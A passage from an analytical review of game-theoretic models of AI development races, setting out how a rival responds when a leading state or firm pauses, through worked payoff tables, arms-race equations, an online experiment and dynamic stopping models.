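| 0.1 | 38% | 9.3% |
| 0.3 | 82% | 2.7% |

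This model differs from Armstrong and colleagues' in what the follower can do. Here, a racing state has one safety level, 0.85, so a follower that is far behind cannot take extra risks to overtake a paused leader. It loses more often, and the leader then wins safely. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a follower that is further behind takes more risks, and still wins if it knows the size of the lead. A large lead therefore makes a pause safer if the trailing rival would keep roughly its usual level of care, but it can make the pause increase risk if a desperate rival could gain a lot of speed by dropping most of its precautions.

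It is uncertain how much speed a developer can gain by cutting precautions. Armstrong and colleagues assume that giving up a unit of safety always adds a unit of speed, down to no precautions at all. A company that has already stopped testing its models thoroughly may have few precautions left to cut, and its progress may depend more on computing power and skilled researchers. In that case, Roussel and colleagues model the follower more realistically.

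### Followers that give up and followers that gamble

A follower can also drop out. Economists have studied this in patent races, where only the first firm to finish its research gets the patent. A firm that is far behind has little chance of winning, so it isn't worth spending more. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) applies the idea to states. A state that learns it is far behind may drop out, which lowers the risk.

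Suppose the prize is worth 100 and staying in the race costs 10. A follower with a 5 percent chance of winning has an expected prize of 5, so it quits. If the leader then pauses long enough to raise the follower's chance to 20 percent, the expected prize rises to 20 and the follower rejoins. If each project independently carries a 10 percent risk, total risk rises from 10 percent before the pause to 19 percent once both projects are running again.

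Patent races are an imperfect guide to AI, however. The loser of a patent race gets nothing, while an AI company in second place can still sell its products and a state can still use its systems. These followers have reasons to continue even if they don't win, so a large lead will not discourage them as easily. Enmity also makes a follower harder to discourage, because a state that considers its rival's victory a disaster will make large sacrifices for a small chance of preventing it.

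*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. The follower can be either discouraged or reckless. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If the rivals are very hostile and the follower is closer to the leader in capability, it cuts corners on safety to try to gain an advantage. In that case, the shared risk falls if the follower catches up.

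A simplified calculation, which is not the one in their paper, makes it easier to see why both hostility and capability matter. A follower that holds back lets the leader win safely, which is worth 1 − e to it. If it rushes, it wins with probability w, causes a disaster with probability r, and otherwise loses to a safe leader. Rushing is worthwhile if

we > r(1 − e)

The left side is what the follower gains by winning instead of losing, multiplied by its chance of doing so. The right side is what the follower loses if a disaster replaces the leader's safe win, multiplied by the chance that this happens.

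If r is 10 percent, a follower with an enmity of 0.6 rushes when its chance of winning is above about 7 percent, while one with an enmity of 0.3 rushes only when its chance is above 23 percent. The more hostile follower therefore waits if its chance is 5 percent but rushes if it is 20 percent, and the less hostile one waits in both cases.

Suppose also that a follower that catches up understands the technology better, so that an early deployment carries a 3 percent risk instead of 10 percent, and that two level rivals both deploy early. If their risks are independent, the total is about 6 percent. Catching up then lowers total risk from 10 to 6 percent if the follower was hostile and already deploying early, but raises it from zero to 6 percent if the follower had been waiting because it was too far behind.

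Under these assumptions, a pause is most dangerous when it ends after the rival has come within reach of the leader but before it has drawn level. If the rival had no realistic chance when the pause began, the pause has moved the race from its safest position to its riskiest. A longer pause would have let the rival draw level and become more careful. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, drawing level is the worst outcome, because level rivals that know each other's position drop every precaution. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether a developer that catches up gains safety knowledge or only capability. A rival that copies the leader's models may gain a great deal of capability without learning how to control it. Its deployments would then stay as risky as before, and the benefit that Stafford and colleagues find when a hostile follower catches up would shrink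 or disappear.

The size of the gap also matters when the leader offers its rival something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper published by GovAI, models a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. When the rewards for being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only for some gap sizes.

### An experiment on falling behind

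All these models make assumptions about how a developer behaves when it is behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (July 2026) tested this behaviour in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online, matched them in pairs and asked each person to play a company in a technology race. The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs and 2,888 decisions.

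In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. A player who chose it against a safe rival earned 2.4 points for the round, and the rival earned 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

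Unsafe development created a risk only for the player who chose it. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In a game of nine rounds, each unsafe choice added about 1, 7 or 10 percentage points to that probability.

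The data supported neither of the two main hypotheses registered in advance. The researchers expected people to be more careful with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with 60 percent, but from the second round on, the 90 percent group made unsafe choices 56.4 percent of the time on average and the 60 percent group 55.8 percent. They also expected a separate test of people's appetite for risk to predict unsafe choices, and it did not. They added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent after seeing how people in the other two had behaved. This group chose unsafe development 64.0 percent of the time. Its difference from each of the other groups is small to moderate, about a third of a standard deviation.

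The finding in the paper's title comes from an unplanned later analysis. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, each step by which a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 percent, and each step behind raised them correspondingly. This fits the models' desperate follower, but the evidence is weak. The estimate is barely significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). The direction of the effect also depends on the previous round's choices. When a player had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, the estimates imply that each further step ahead raised the odds of another unsafe choice by about 19 percent. In a simpler analysis that ignores these differences, position has no significant effect.

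The rival's last move predicted behavior much better. Among players who had just been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe (p = 0.002). This association doesn't prove cause, because each choice also reflects earlier events in the game, but it suggests that a careful leader may influence its rival through its conduct as well as the size of its lead.

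The experiment is weaker evidence about a pause than its framing suggests. Even the safe choice moved a player forward, so it was closer to slowing down than to pausing. Both players in each pair also started level, and one could get ahead only by choosing unsafe development more often than the other. This makes it hard to separate the effect of having a lead from the habits of the players who gained one. Fernández Domingos and Han also note that real races are longer and involve more actors and less certain information. The most important difference from the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Stafford and colleagues is that a setback harmed only the player who suffered it. A trailing player could take risks without endangering the other, and a player who lost the race faced no setback.

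## Whether the rival's best answer to a pause is to pause or to race

When a leader pauses, its rival can pause too or race to get ahead. Which it prefers depends on what it gains by racing and how much danger racing adds. In the simplest models, each side chooses once, without knowing what the other has chosen.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two equally capable countries that choose between a baseline speed and a faster one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still finishes first with probability w, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c. Choosing the baseline speed is closer to slowing down than to stopping, but the same reasoning applies to any pause that leaves the pausing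 country some chance of winning.

A country that races against a restrained rival raises its chance of finishing first from one half to 1 − w. The temptation to race is therefore worth

T = (0.5 − w)(A − B)

If T is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country races whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. If c is larger than T, it is a trust game, also known as a stag hunt, in which a country prefers to hold back as long as its rival does.

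In this model, a country always does best to race against a racing rival, because it loses c either way. This can change if a second racer adds a further danger, d, for example because two racing countries cut more corners or come closer to war. Abraham and colleagues do not include this term. Adding it makes a third game possible when d > T > c. Each country then wants to race only if the other holds back, as in chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

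The tables below use A = 10, B = 2 and w = 0.25, so T is 2. The first number in each cell is Country 1's payoff.

Prisoner's dilemma (c = 1, d = 0):

| | Country 2 pauses | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 pauses | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1 races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Trust game (c = 3, d = 0):

| | Country 2 pauses | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 pauses | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Country 1 races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

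Chicken (c = 1, d = 3):

| | Country 2 pauses | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 pauses | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1 races | 7, 3 | 2, 2 |

Suppose both countries are racing and Country 1 pauses. In the prisoner's dilemma, Country 2 keeps racing because it gets 7 by racing and 6 by pausing. The shared loss stays at 1, and the pause only moves 2 units from Country 1 to Country 2. In the trust game, Country 2 gets 6 by pausing and 5 by racing, so it pauses too if it knows that Country 1 has stopped, and the shared loss disappears. If it doesn't know, it should pause only if it thinks Country 1 is more than two-thirds likely to pause.

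In chicken, Country 2 also keeps racing, but the shared loss falls from 4 to 1 and Country 1 is better off. A pause can therefore lower total risk even when the rival takes advantage of it. The danger is that a pause may draw in a rival that had been holding back. If Country 1 was racing alone and then stops for good, Country 2 starts to race, so the shared loss stays at 1 and only the likely winner changes.

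Economists call two countries' choices strategic complements if a pause by one makes the other more inclined to pause, and strategic substitutes if it makes the other more inclined to race. In these games, racing gains a country T − c against a paused rival and T − d against a racing one. The choices are therefore complements if the first racer adds more danger (c) than the second (d), and substitutes if the second adds more. Two independent projects that each carry a 10 percent risk are weak complements, since the first adds 10 percentage points of risk and the second adds 9. Chicken requires substitutes, so two racing projects must be more dangerous together than their separate risks suggest.

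### Richardson's equations and a one-sided cut

The best-known equations for an arms race assume that restraint invites restraint. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist, developed them in the 1930s:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two sides' levels of arms. Each side builds up in response to the other's arms (k and l), slows down under the burden of its own (a and b), and has a standing grievance or ambition (g and h). For AI, x and y could stand for spending on capability research.

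If a and b are 1, k and l are 0.5, and g and h are 10, both sides settle at 20. If one side cuts to 10 and stays there, the other gradually falls by half as much, to 15. If the cut is temporary and the first side goes back to its old way of reacting, both return to 20.

When the reactions are strong compared with the burdens (kl greater than ab), a temporary cut can change the direction of the race. Suppose k and l are 2, a and b are still 1, and g and h are −10, with the negative values representing goodwill. If both sides start at 12, their arms grow without limit. If one side cuts to below 8, it rearms somewhat at first, but both levels eventually fall toward zero. A smaller cut only delays the escalation.

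These results depend on k and l being positive. If the rival instead built half a unit more for each unit the first side gave up, a lasting cut by the first side from 20 to 10 would raise the rival's level from 20 to 25. The equations also leave out the possibility of winning by building while the other side pauses. They describe how a one-sided cut spreads if rivals react to each other's arms, but not why a rival would react that way.

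### Races that begin with fear

A state that would arm only because it expects its rival to arm has a reason to hold back if the rival does. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004), two states decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Almost always, each state would most prefer that neither arm, but would arm if it expected the other to. There is also a small probability that a state wants to arm whatever the other does, and neither knows which kind of state the other is. Baliga and Sjöström find conditions under which the only equilibrium is an arms race with probability one.

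A small suspicion can grow until every state arms. Suppose arming against an unarmed rival brings a benefit of 0.5, and being unarmed against an armed rival brings a loss of 12. The cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and each state knows only its own cost. The 5 percent of states whose cost is below 0.5 arm in any case. A state that expects only those states to arm sees a 5 percent chance of facing an armed rival, so it arms if its cost is below about 1.1, which raises the share that arm to 11 percent. States that expect this have more reason to arm, and repeating the reasoning raises the share to 17 percent, then 25 percent, and finally 100 percent. The 2001 version of *Arms Races and Negotiations* calls this a "multiplier effect".

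The chain depends on reluctance varying by small degrees from state to state. If every state outside the first 5 percent had a cost of at least 2, the initial suspicion would not lead any of them to arm, and the spiral would not start.

In the original example, a pause that the rival could see and expected to last would remove its fear, so only the 5 percent of states that always want to arm would still do so. Baliga and Sjöström show that if such states are rare enough, even exchanging messages that don't directly affect payoffs can bring the probability of an arms race close to zero in one equilibrium.

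A pause removes only one motive for racing, the desire for safety. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) starts from Thomas Hobbes's distinction between attacking for gain and attacking for safety. A rival that races for safety can slow down when the leader stops, while one that races for gain now has a better chance of winning.

### A leader that pauses while its follower races

Roussel and colleagues add fear of the technology itself. Whether a state pauses or races in their model depends on four quantities:

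- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage.
- The winner's advantage, W, works like enmity, so losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W.
- The cost of losing control, C, is the harm from a catastrophe, measured against the value of a safe victory. It can be greater than 1, so a state can consider a catastrophe far worse than defeat.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how often the weaker side wins.

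As before, the safety level s is 0.85 (a 15 percent risk) for a state that races and 1 for a state that pauses. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ, or by about 4.5 when σ is 0.1.

Each state has two thresholds. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state prefers to pause if its rival pauses when

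C > W(1 − e^(−B))q/(1 − s) − 1

It prefers to pause even if its rival races when

C > sW(e^B − 1)q/(1 − s) − 1

With s at 0.85 and σ at 0.1, the threshold for joining a rival's pause is 5.18Wq − 1, and the threshold for pausing alone is 19.7Wq − 1. A state must therefore fear a catastrophe more to pause alone than to join a rival's pause. This makes the choices complements, so a game of chicken can't arise at these settings.

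The thresholds produce four outcomes. In "Preemption", both states race. In "Trust", both race or both pause, depending on what each expects the other to do. In "Safe Harmony", both pause, and in "Subversion", the leader pauses while the follower races. The table shows the values of C that lead to each outcome when the loser gets nothing and σ is 0.1.

| Lead | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
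|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.3 | never | never | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

Subversion requires a lead of more than about 0.13. This is close to 0.15, the speed advantage the follower gains by racing while the leader pauses. A leader further ahead can give up this much speed and still probably win, so it prefers safety. The follower has little chance of winning unless it races.

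With a lead of 0.3 and a C of 2, the formulas give the following payoffs, with the leader's first and the risk of catastrophe in brackets:

| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.95, 0.05 (0%) | 0.76, 0.10 (2.7%) |
| Leader races | 0.54, −0.29 (14.8%) | 0.51, −0.26 (15%) |

Whatever the other does, the leader does better by pausing and the follower does better by racing. If the leader pauses, racing raises the follower's chance of winning from 5 to 18 percent and doubles its payoff. The leader would prefer the follower to pause too, but its payoff is still 0.76, compared with 0.51 if both raced. In this case, the pause lowers total risk even though the follower responds by racing.

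If the follower feared a catastrophe more, with a C of 5 for example, its best response to the leader's pause would be to pause too. It would also pause at a lower C if losing the race were less bad. It needs a C of at least 3.9 to join the pause when W is 1, but only 2.5 when W is 0.7. The follower is therefore more likely to match the pause if the leader credibly offers to share the benefits of AI.

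Raising σ to 0.2 lowers the same threshold to 1.9. Roussel and colleagues interpret this as the effect of doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. But one of the two states always wins in their formulas, so σ measures how much luck matters in the contest. To represent doubt about whether anyone can win, the model would need a third outcome in which neither state succeeds.

### What changes if racing is not always a 15 percent risk

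Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent estimate on surveys of AI researchers. They cite data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. These answers are about advanced AI in general, so they do not show how much of the danger comes from racing or how much a pause would remove.

The figure also sets the speed of a racing state, because the model treats every unit of safety given up as a gain in speed. If racing carried a 30 percent risk, a follower 0.3 behind would have an even chance of beating a paused leader. Total risk under the leader's pause would then be 15 percent instead of 2.7 percent. That would still be half the 30 percent risk if both raced.

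Roussel and colleagues argue that a choice between only two levels of safety is closer to how governments decide than a continuous scale is, but they suggest adding a third option in which a state continues development with more attention to safety.

Allowing the follower to choose any level of risk while the leader pauses can raise or lower total risk. With a lead of 0.3 and a C of 2, the follower would accept a risk of about 20 percent, and total risk would be 5.4 percent, twice the original figure. With a C of 1, it would accept about 30 percent, and total risk would be 15 percent. With a C of 5, where the original follower pauses completely, it would accept about 6 percent, and total risk would be about 0.5 percent.

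This calculation keeps the leader paused and does not ask whether it would still want to be once the follower took greater risks.

### What winning would be worth

Much of the case for racing depends on a high W. Aschenbrenner expects states with superintelligence to have "complete dominance over those who don't", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". If the winner can dominate everyone else, a state gains little from losing safely and has a strong reason to use a rival's pause to get ahead.

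*Against racing to AGI* questions whether the first state to build AGI would gain such an advantage. It treats AI progress as a series of capability levels, where a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A very rapid acceleration could create a large enough gap, but it would also make the state more likely to lose control of its AI, which would prevent it from dominating any other state.

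Nuclear weapons are central to this question, because a state that can still retaliate is hard to dominate. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. But Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) presents a debate over whether AGI would transform the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors access to destructive capabilities.

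*Against racing to AGI* uses payoff tables to show how such doubts change the game. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and pausing alone 0. The dangers of a race then reduce the value of mutual racing to 1, but neither side's best response changes, since 1 is still better than 0. Doubts about a decisive advantage reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint, so racing is no longer the better response to a pause.

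The last step matters most, but it only produces a tie, and the prisoner's dilemma would return if racing alone were worth 3.1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the payoffs matters, but the disagreement is about that order. They also note that extinction could be much worse than a rival's dominance. If that made mutual racing worth less than 0, pausing would be the best response even to a rival certain to race.

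Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, instead accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that this makes racing self-defeating. Such an advantage requires a sudden leap in military power that defeats nuclear deterrence. But a rival that saw this coming would consider the project a threat to its survival and might attack data centers or chip factories before the project was finished. People would also be most likely to lose control of the system during a sudden leap. Even if they kept control, whoever directed the system would gain enough power at home to endanger democracy.

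Katzke and Futerman conclude that the superpowers face a trust game, in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. This holds only if a state would be worse off racing alone than under mutual restraint. A lone racer does face all three dangers: attack by its rival, loss of control over its AI, and concentration of power at home. But it may not take them seriously. A government might believe that its paused rival would not dare to attack or that its own engineers could keep control, and a ruler with no democracy to protect might welcome more power at home. A state that thinks this way would still race during its rival's pause, even if Katzke and Futerman are right about the dangers.

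The two papers agree that a state that races to win can provoke a rival that might otherwise have held back. *Against racing to AGI* takes no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to race regardless, because it considers such certainty unrealistic. By holding back, a state avoids giving its rival evidence that restraint is hopeless, and it can still use deterrence or offers of cooperation to discourage the rival from racing.

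This argument is stronger if the rival has not already started racing. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues describe how one critic of a pause, the think tank American Enterprise Institute, cited as evidence to the contrary a plan by the head of the Chinese company Alibaba to pursue superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. A company's plan does not establish what its government intends. But even a rival that isn't racing toward superintelligence could overtake a paused leader through ordinary commercial development if the pause is long.

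### Competition among companies

Companies face a similar choice, but usually with more than one rival. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts a larger share of those resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

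There is also a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to benefit from AGI. Above it, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off, because staying out offers no protection from a catastrophe. The states in Tan's *The Suicide Region* race for the same reason.

A toy calculation with invented numbers reproduces these findings. Each firm has one unit of effort and puts a share v into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning is its share of all the effort spent on speed. If it wins, it causes a catastrophe with probability v. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a catastrophe costs every firm 1. With n firms, each chooses

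v = (n − 1)/(3n − 1)

| Number of firms | Risk of catastrophe | Expected payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 |

If one of two firms commits to putting only 10 percent of its effort into speed, the other's best response is to reduce its own share from 20 to about 15 percent, because it needs less speed to stay competitive and a catastrophe would hurt it too. Total risk falls from 20 to 13 percent, and both firms gain. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, similarly reports that in the full model, if one company credibly commits to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too.

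The commitment has to be binding, because once the second firm has settled on 15 percent, the first would do better by raising its own share to about 18 percent. A leader that commits to full safety in the model of Armstrong and colleagues faces the same problem.

One firm's restraint lowers risk less when the industry is crowded. If one of five firms leaves the race, the other four slow down only slightly, and the risk falls from 29 to 27 percent. The expected payoff of the firm that leaves drops from −0.14 to −0.27. Such a firm could reasonably refuse to pause alone while supporting a rule that slows every firm. UChicago Harris suggests this as one reason why AI companies have called for regulation while investing billions of dollars in development.

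In the full model, less computing power does not always make AI safer. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the probability of catastrophe once AGI arrives reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few competitors, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend part of them on safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can sometimes help, even though it adds a competitor, because it can encourage private firms to be more careful.

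## How rivals respond when both can change speed over time

AI developers watch each other and adjust their speed over time, so a leader that pauses can see how its rival responds and may be able to resume. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh built two models of this in 2026. Both have two equally capable firms, though Fudenberg and Koh suggest the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the versions described here, each firm immediately sees what the other is doing and knows that the other is rational. Restraint is harder when firms detect each other's actions late or doubt each other's rationality, as discussed later.

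### When a stop is final

In *Racing to Ruin*, published in July, both firms advance at the same fixed speed. Each can stop at any time but can't start again, so a firm's capability equals the time it has spent developing. Profits rise with a firm's own capability and fall with its rival's. Only development carries a risk of disaster, which would permanently end both firms' profits.

At every moment, a firm compares the percentage rate at which its profits would grow if it continued with the hazard rate, since a disaster would cost it all its future profits. Early on, profit growth exceeds the hazard rate, so a firm would continue even if its rival had just stopped. The "ceiling" is the first date at which this is no longer true for two firms that are level with each other.

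One example treats the market as a contest. Each firm earns a share of a prize, and the prize grows at rate b as the firm's own capability rises. With capabilities x₁ and x₂, the first firm's share is

e^(wx₁) / (e^(wx₁) + e^(wx₂))

The contest weight, w, measures how strongly market share depends on being ahead. At w = 0, the firms split the market evenly whatever they do. When they are level, each can raise its profits at the rate b + w/2 by continuing while its rival stands still. If the hazard rate starts at λ₀ and grows at rate κ, the ceiling is

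ln[(b + w/2)/λ₀] / κ

The table uses a prize growth of 0.3, an initial hazard of 0.2 and a hazard growth of 0.4. The last column comes from adding up the hazard until the ceiling.

| Contest weight | Ceiling | Probability of disaster if both firms stop there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 22% |
| 1 | 3.47 | 78% |
| 2 | 4.68 | 94% |

Rivalry alone raises the ceiling from 1.01 to 3.47. If the two firms could only move together, their market shares would stay at one half and each would gain only from the growth of the prize, so both would want to stop at 1.01 whatever the contest weight. With a contest weight of 1 and a discount rate of 0.1, each would expect about 45 percent more profit from stopping together at 1.01 than at 3.47. But neither can rely on the other to stop at 1.01, because once one firm has stopped there, the other can raise its profits at a rate of 0.8 while the hazard is only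 0.3.

At the ceiling, the hazard has also reached 0.8. If one firm stops, the other stops immediately, because continuing would raise the hazard for smaller and smaller gains in market share. This is also why the frontier never passes the ceiling. Each firm knows it could end the danger by stopping, since its rival would stop too. Continuing would not be worth the risk even if the rival stood still, and it is worth less if the rival keeps advancing.

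A firm that stops before the ceiling doesn't get the same response. Suppose the contest weight is 1 and one firm stops at date 1. The other continues until about 2.33, when its share of the market has risen to 79 percent and further gains no longer justify the danger. The probability of disaster is then 54 percent instead of 78 percent, even though the rival has overtaken the firm that stopped. The firm that stopped can expect only about half the profit it would have had if both had continued to the ceiling, while its rival can expect nearly twice as much.

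A firm can profit from stopping early if the contest is steep enough. The earlier it stops, the sooner its rival has most of the market and the less the rival can gain by going further. With a contest weight of 2, the first firm does best by stopping at about 3.9. Its rival then continues to about 4.2, short of the ceiling at 4.68, and the probability of disaster falls from 94 to 88 percent. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct with these numbers, the firms stop together at the ceiling if the contest weight is below about 1.8, and at different dates if it is higher.

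Rivalry does not always add this much danger. In another example, capability lowers the firms' production costs and the hazard rate is constant at 0.5. A firm whose rival never developed anything would stop at 0.51, and the ceiling is slightly higher, at 0.59. The probability of disaster is therefore between 23 and 25 percent. How far competition pushes the frontier depends on how much of each firm's gain comes from taking business from the other, which is hard to measure for AI companies in a fast-growing market.

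The results also depend on the danger ending when development ends. Fudenberg and Koh consider a variant in which the hazard stays at its highest level after both firms have stopped. Stopping then prevents only the further growth of the hazard. Level firms want to stop together only when their gain from continuing is no larger than

(growth of the hazard per unit of time) / (discount rate + hazard)

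With the numbers above, this ratio never exceeds 0.4. Two firms that are level and have a contest weight of 1 gain 0.8 by continuing, so they never reach a date at which both want to stop. Adding the same amount to the hazard at every date makes stopping even less attractive, because firms that already expect a disaster have less to lose. In the original version, by contrast, a higher hazard always makes the ceiling come earlier.

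Fudenberg and Koh also conjecture that if total risk depended on both firms' capabilities, one firm's pause might lead its rival to continue for longer, because continuing would be safer. This would reduce the benefit of a pause under independent risks, since the earlier calculation of that benefit assumed that the rival did not react.

### When a firm can pause and start again

Fudenberg and Koh's September model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, is the one with a rising safety threshold. Firms can choose any speed from 0 (a full stop) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. A leader at the threshold stays safe by advancing at g, the speed at which the threshold rises.

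A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance at the same speed. Both discount future profits at rate r.

The danger of racing usually changes as the frontier gets further above the threshold. To compare this danger with profits, Fudenberg and Koh define the effective hazard as the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the threshold as profitable as it is under the changing rate. They then compare two patterns. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader does whatever is most profitable given that response. Once the firms are both at the threshold, both pace.

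| Effective hazard | Which patterns are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

The lower cutoff is what a firm gains when both firms race instead of pacing. Each moves faster by 1 − g, and profits grow by α − β for every unit that both advance. If the hazard is smaller than this gain, the firms prefer racing together to pacing together, so they have nothing to coordinate on. The upper cutoff is what a firm gains by racing against a rival that will race anyway. The firm's choice does not affect the rival's speed, so this cutoff does not depend on β. If the hazard exceeds the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold will slow down for a while whatever its rival does.

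In the middle range, each firm wants to do what it expects its rival to do, whether that is pacing or racing. Public statements by AI executives resemble this case. As *Racing to Ruin* recounts, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed but said it would be very hard to have an enforceable agreement.

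### A slowdown with two possible endings

A worked example in the September model shows how much the rival's later behavior matters. With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs, so racing and pacing are both equilibria. The leader is exactly at the safety threshold, and its rival is 0.1 behind.

All values below are expected discounted profits divided by the leader's current rate of profit. If both firms race, profits grow at α − β = 1, and the leader gets

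1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.3448

If two level firms both pace, profits grow at only half that rate, but there is no danger. Each firm gets

1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4

Suppose the leader slows to a speed of 0.5 while its rival races. The rival gains 0.5 per unit of time and catches up after 0.2. Until then, the leader's profits stay flat, because its own progress adds as much as the rival's takes away. If this went on forever, it would be worth 1/3 to the leader. The slowdown is therefore worth

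1/3 + e^(−0.6) × (value once the firms are level − 1/3)

where e^(−0.6), or about 0.55, is the weight the leader gives to what happens after the rival catches up.

| What happens | Value to the leader | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both race from the start | 0.3448 | Begins at once and grows |
| The leader slows until caught, then both race | 0.3396 | Begins 0.2 later and grows |
| The leader slows until caught, then both pace | 0.370 | None |

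Slowing down costs the leader 1.5 percent of its expected profits if its rival always races. If the rival stops racing once it catches up, the same slowdown earns the leader about 7 percent more than racing would and leads to lasting safety.

The leader can't tell which of these will happen while the rival is catching up, because the rival races until the firms are level in both cases, even if it intends to pace afterwards. A rival that races during a leader's slowdown has therefore not necessarily rejected restraint. With these numbers, the slowdown is worth trying if the leader thinks the rival is more than about 17 percent likely to pace once it has caught up, provided the leader can resume racing immediately if the rival doesn't.

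In the September model, a larger lead makes a pause less attractive, the opposite of the result in Roussel and colleagues' model. A leader that is further ahead has to wait longer for its rival to catch up, and gives up more in the meantime. With a lead of 0.3, slowing down is worth 0.3443, slightly less than racing, even if the rival will pace afterwards. The results differ because Roussel and colleagues reward the leader for winning a single contest, which a large lead makes likely even during a pause. In the September model nobody ever wins, and a leader profits from its advantage only while it keeps it.

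The size of the lead also matters for total risk. A leader on the threshold with a lead of 0.3 can keep the frontier safe for 0.6 units of time before an always-racing rival catches up, three times as long as with a lead of 0.1. The leader that could hold off the danger for longest may therefore have the least commercial reason to do so.

Firms may also be too far above the threshold to want to wait. In the worked case, the limit for two firms that are level with each other is about 0.65 units above the threshold. They prefer to stop completely until safety catches up, and then keep pace with it, only if they are below this limit. Above it, they prefer to race forever, because waiting would take at least 1.3 units of time and the danger would continue throughout. A firm that delays a pause can pass this limit, so a pause that would have been profitable earlier may no longer be.

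Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever the frontier is above the threshold, with the same values of α and β, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the upper cutoff to 0.8, and only pacing remains an equilibrium. If g falls below 0.1, racing is the only equilibrium. But when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, even very fast safety progress may not rule out racing, because a racing firm then hardly gets ahead of the threshold and so runs little risk.

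### Protection from the rival's fear

When one firm pauses in the September model, its rival still has reasons of its own not to go too far above the threshold, because disaster would end the rival's profits too. This gives the pausing firm some protection.

Suppose two firms are both at the safety threshold and one pauses. The other firm alone now determines the frontier. It can move past the threshold and endanger itself, or wait for the threshold to rise and then advance safely to the new level. If waiting is more profitable, the firm protects both its own business and the paused firm by waiting.

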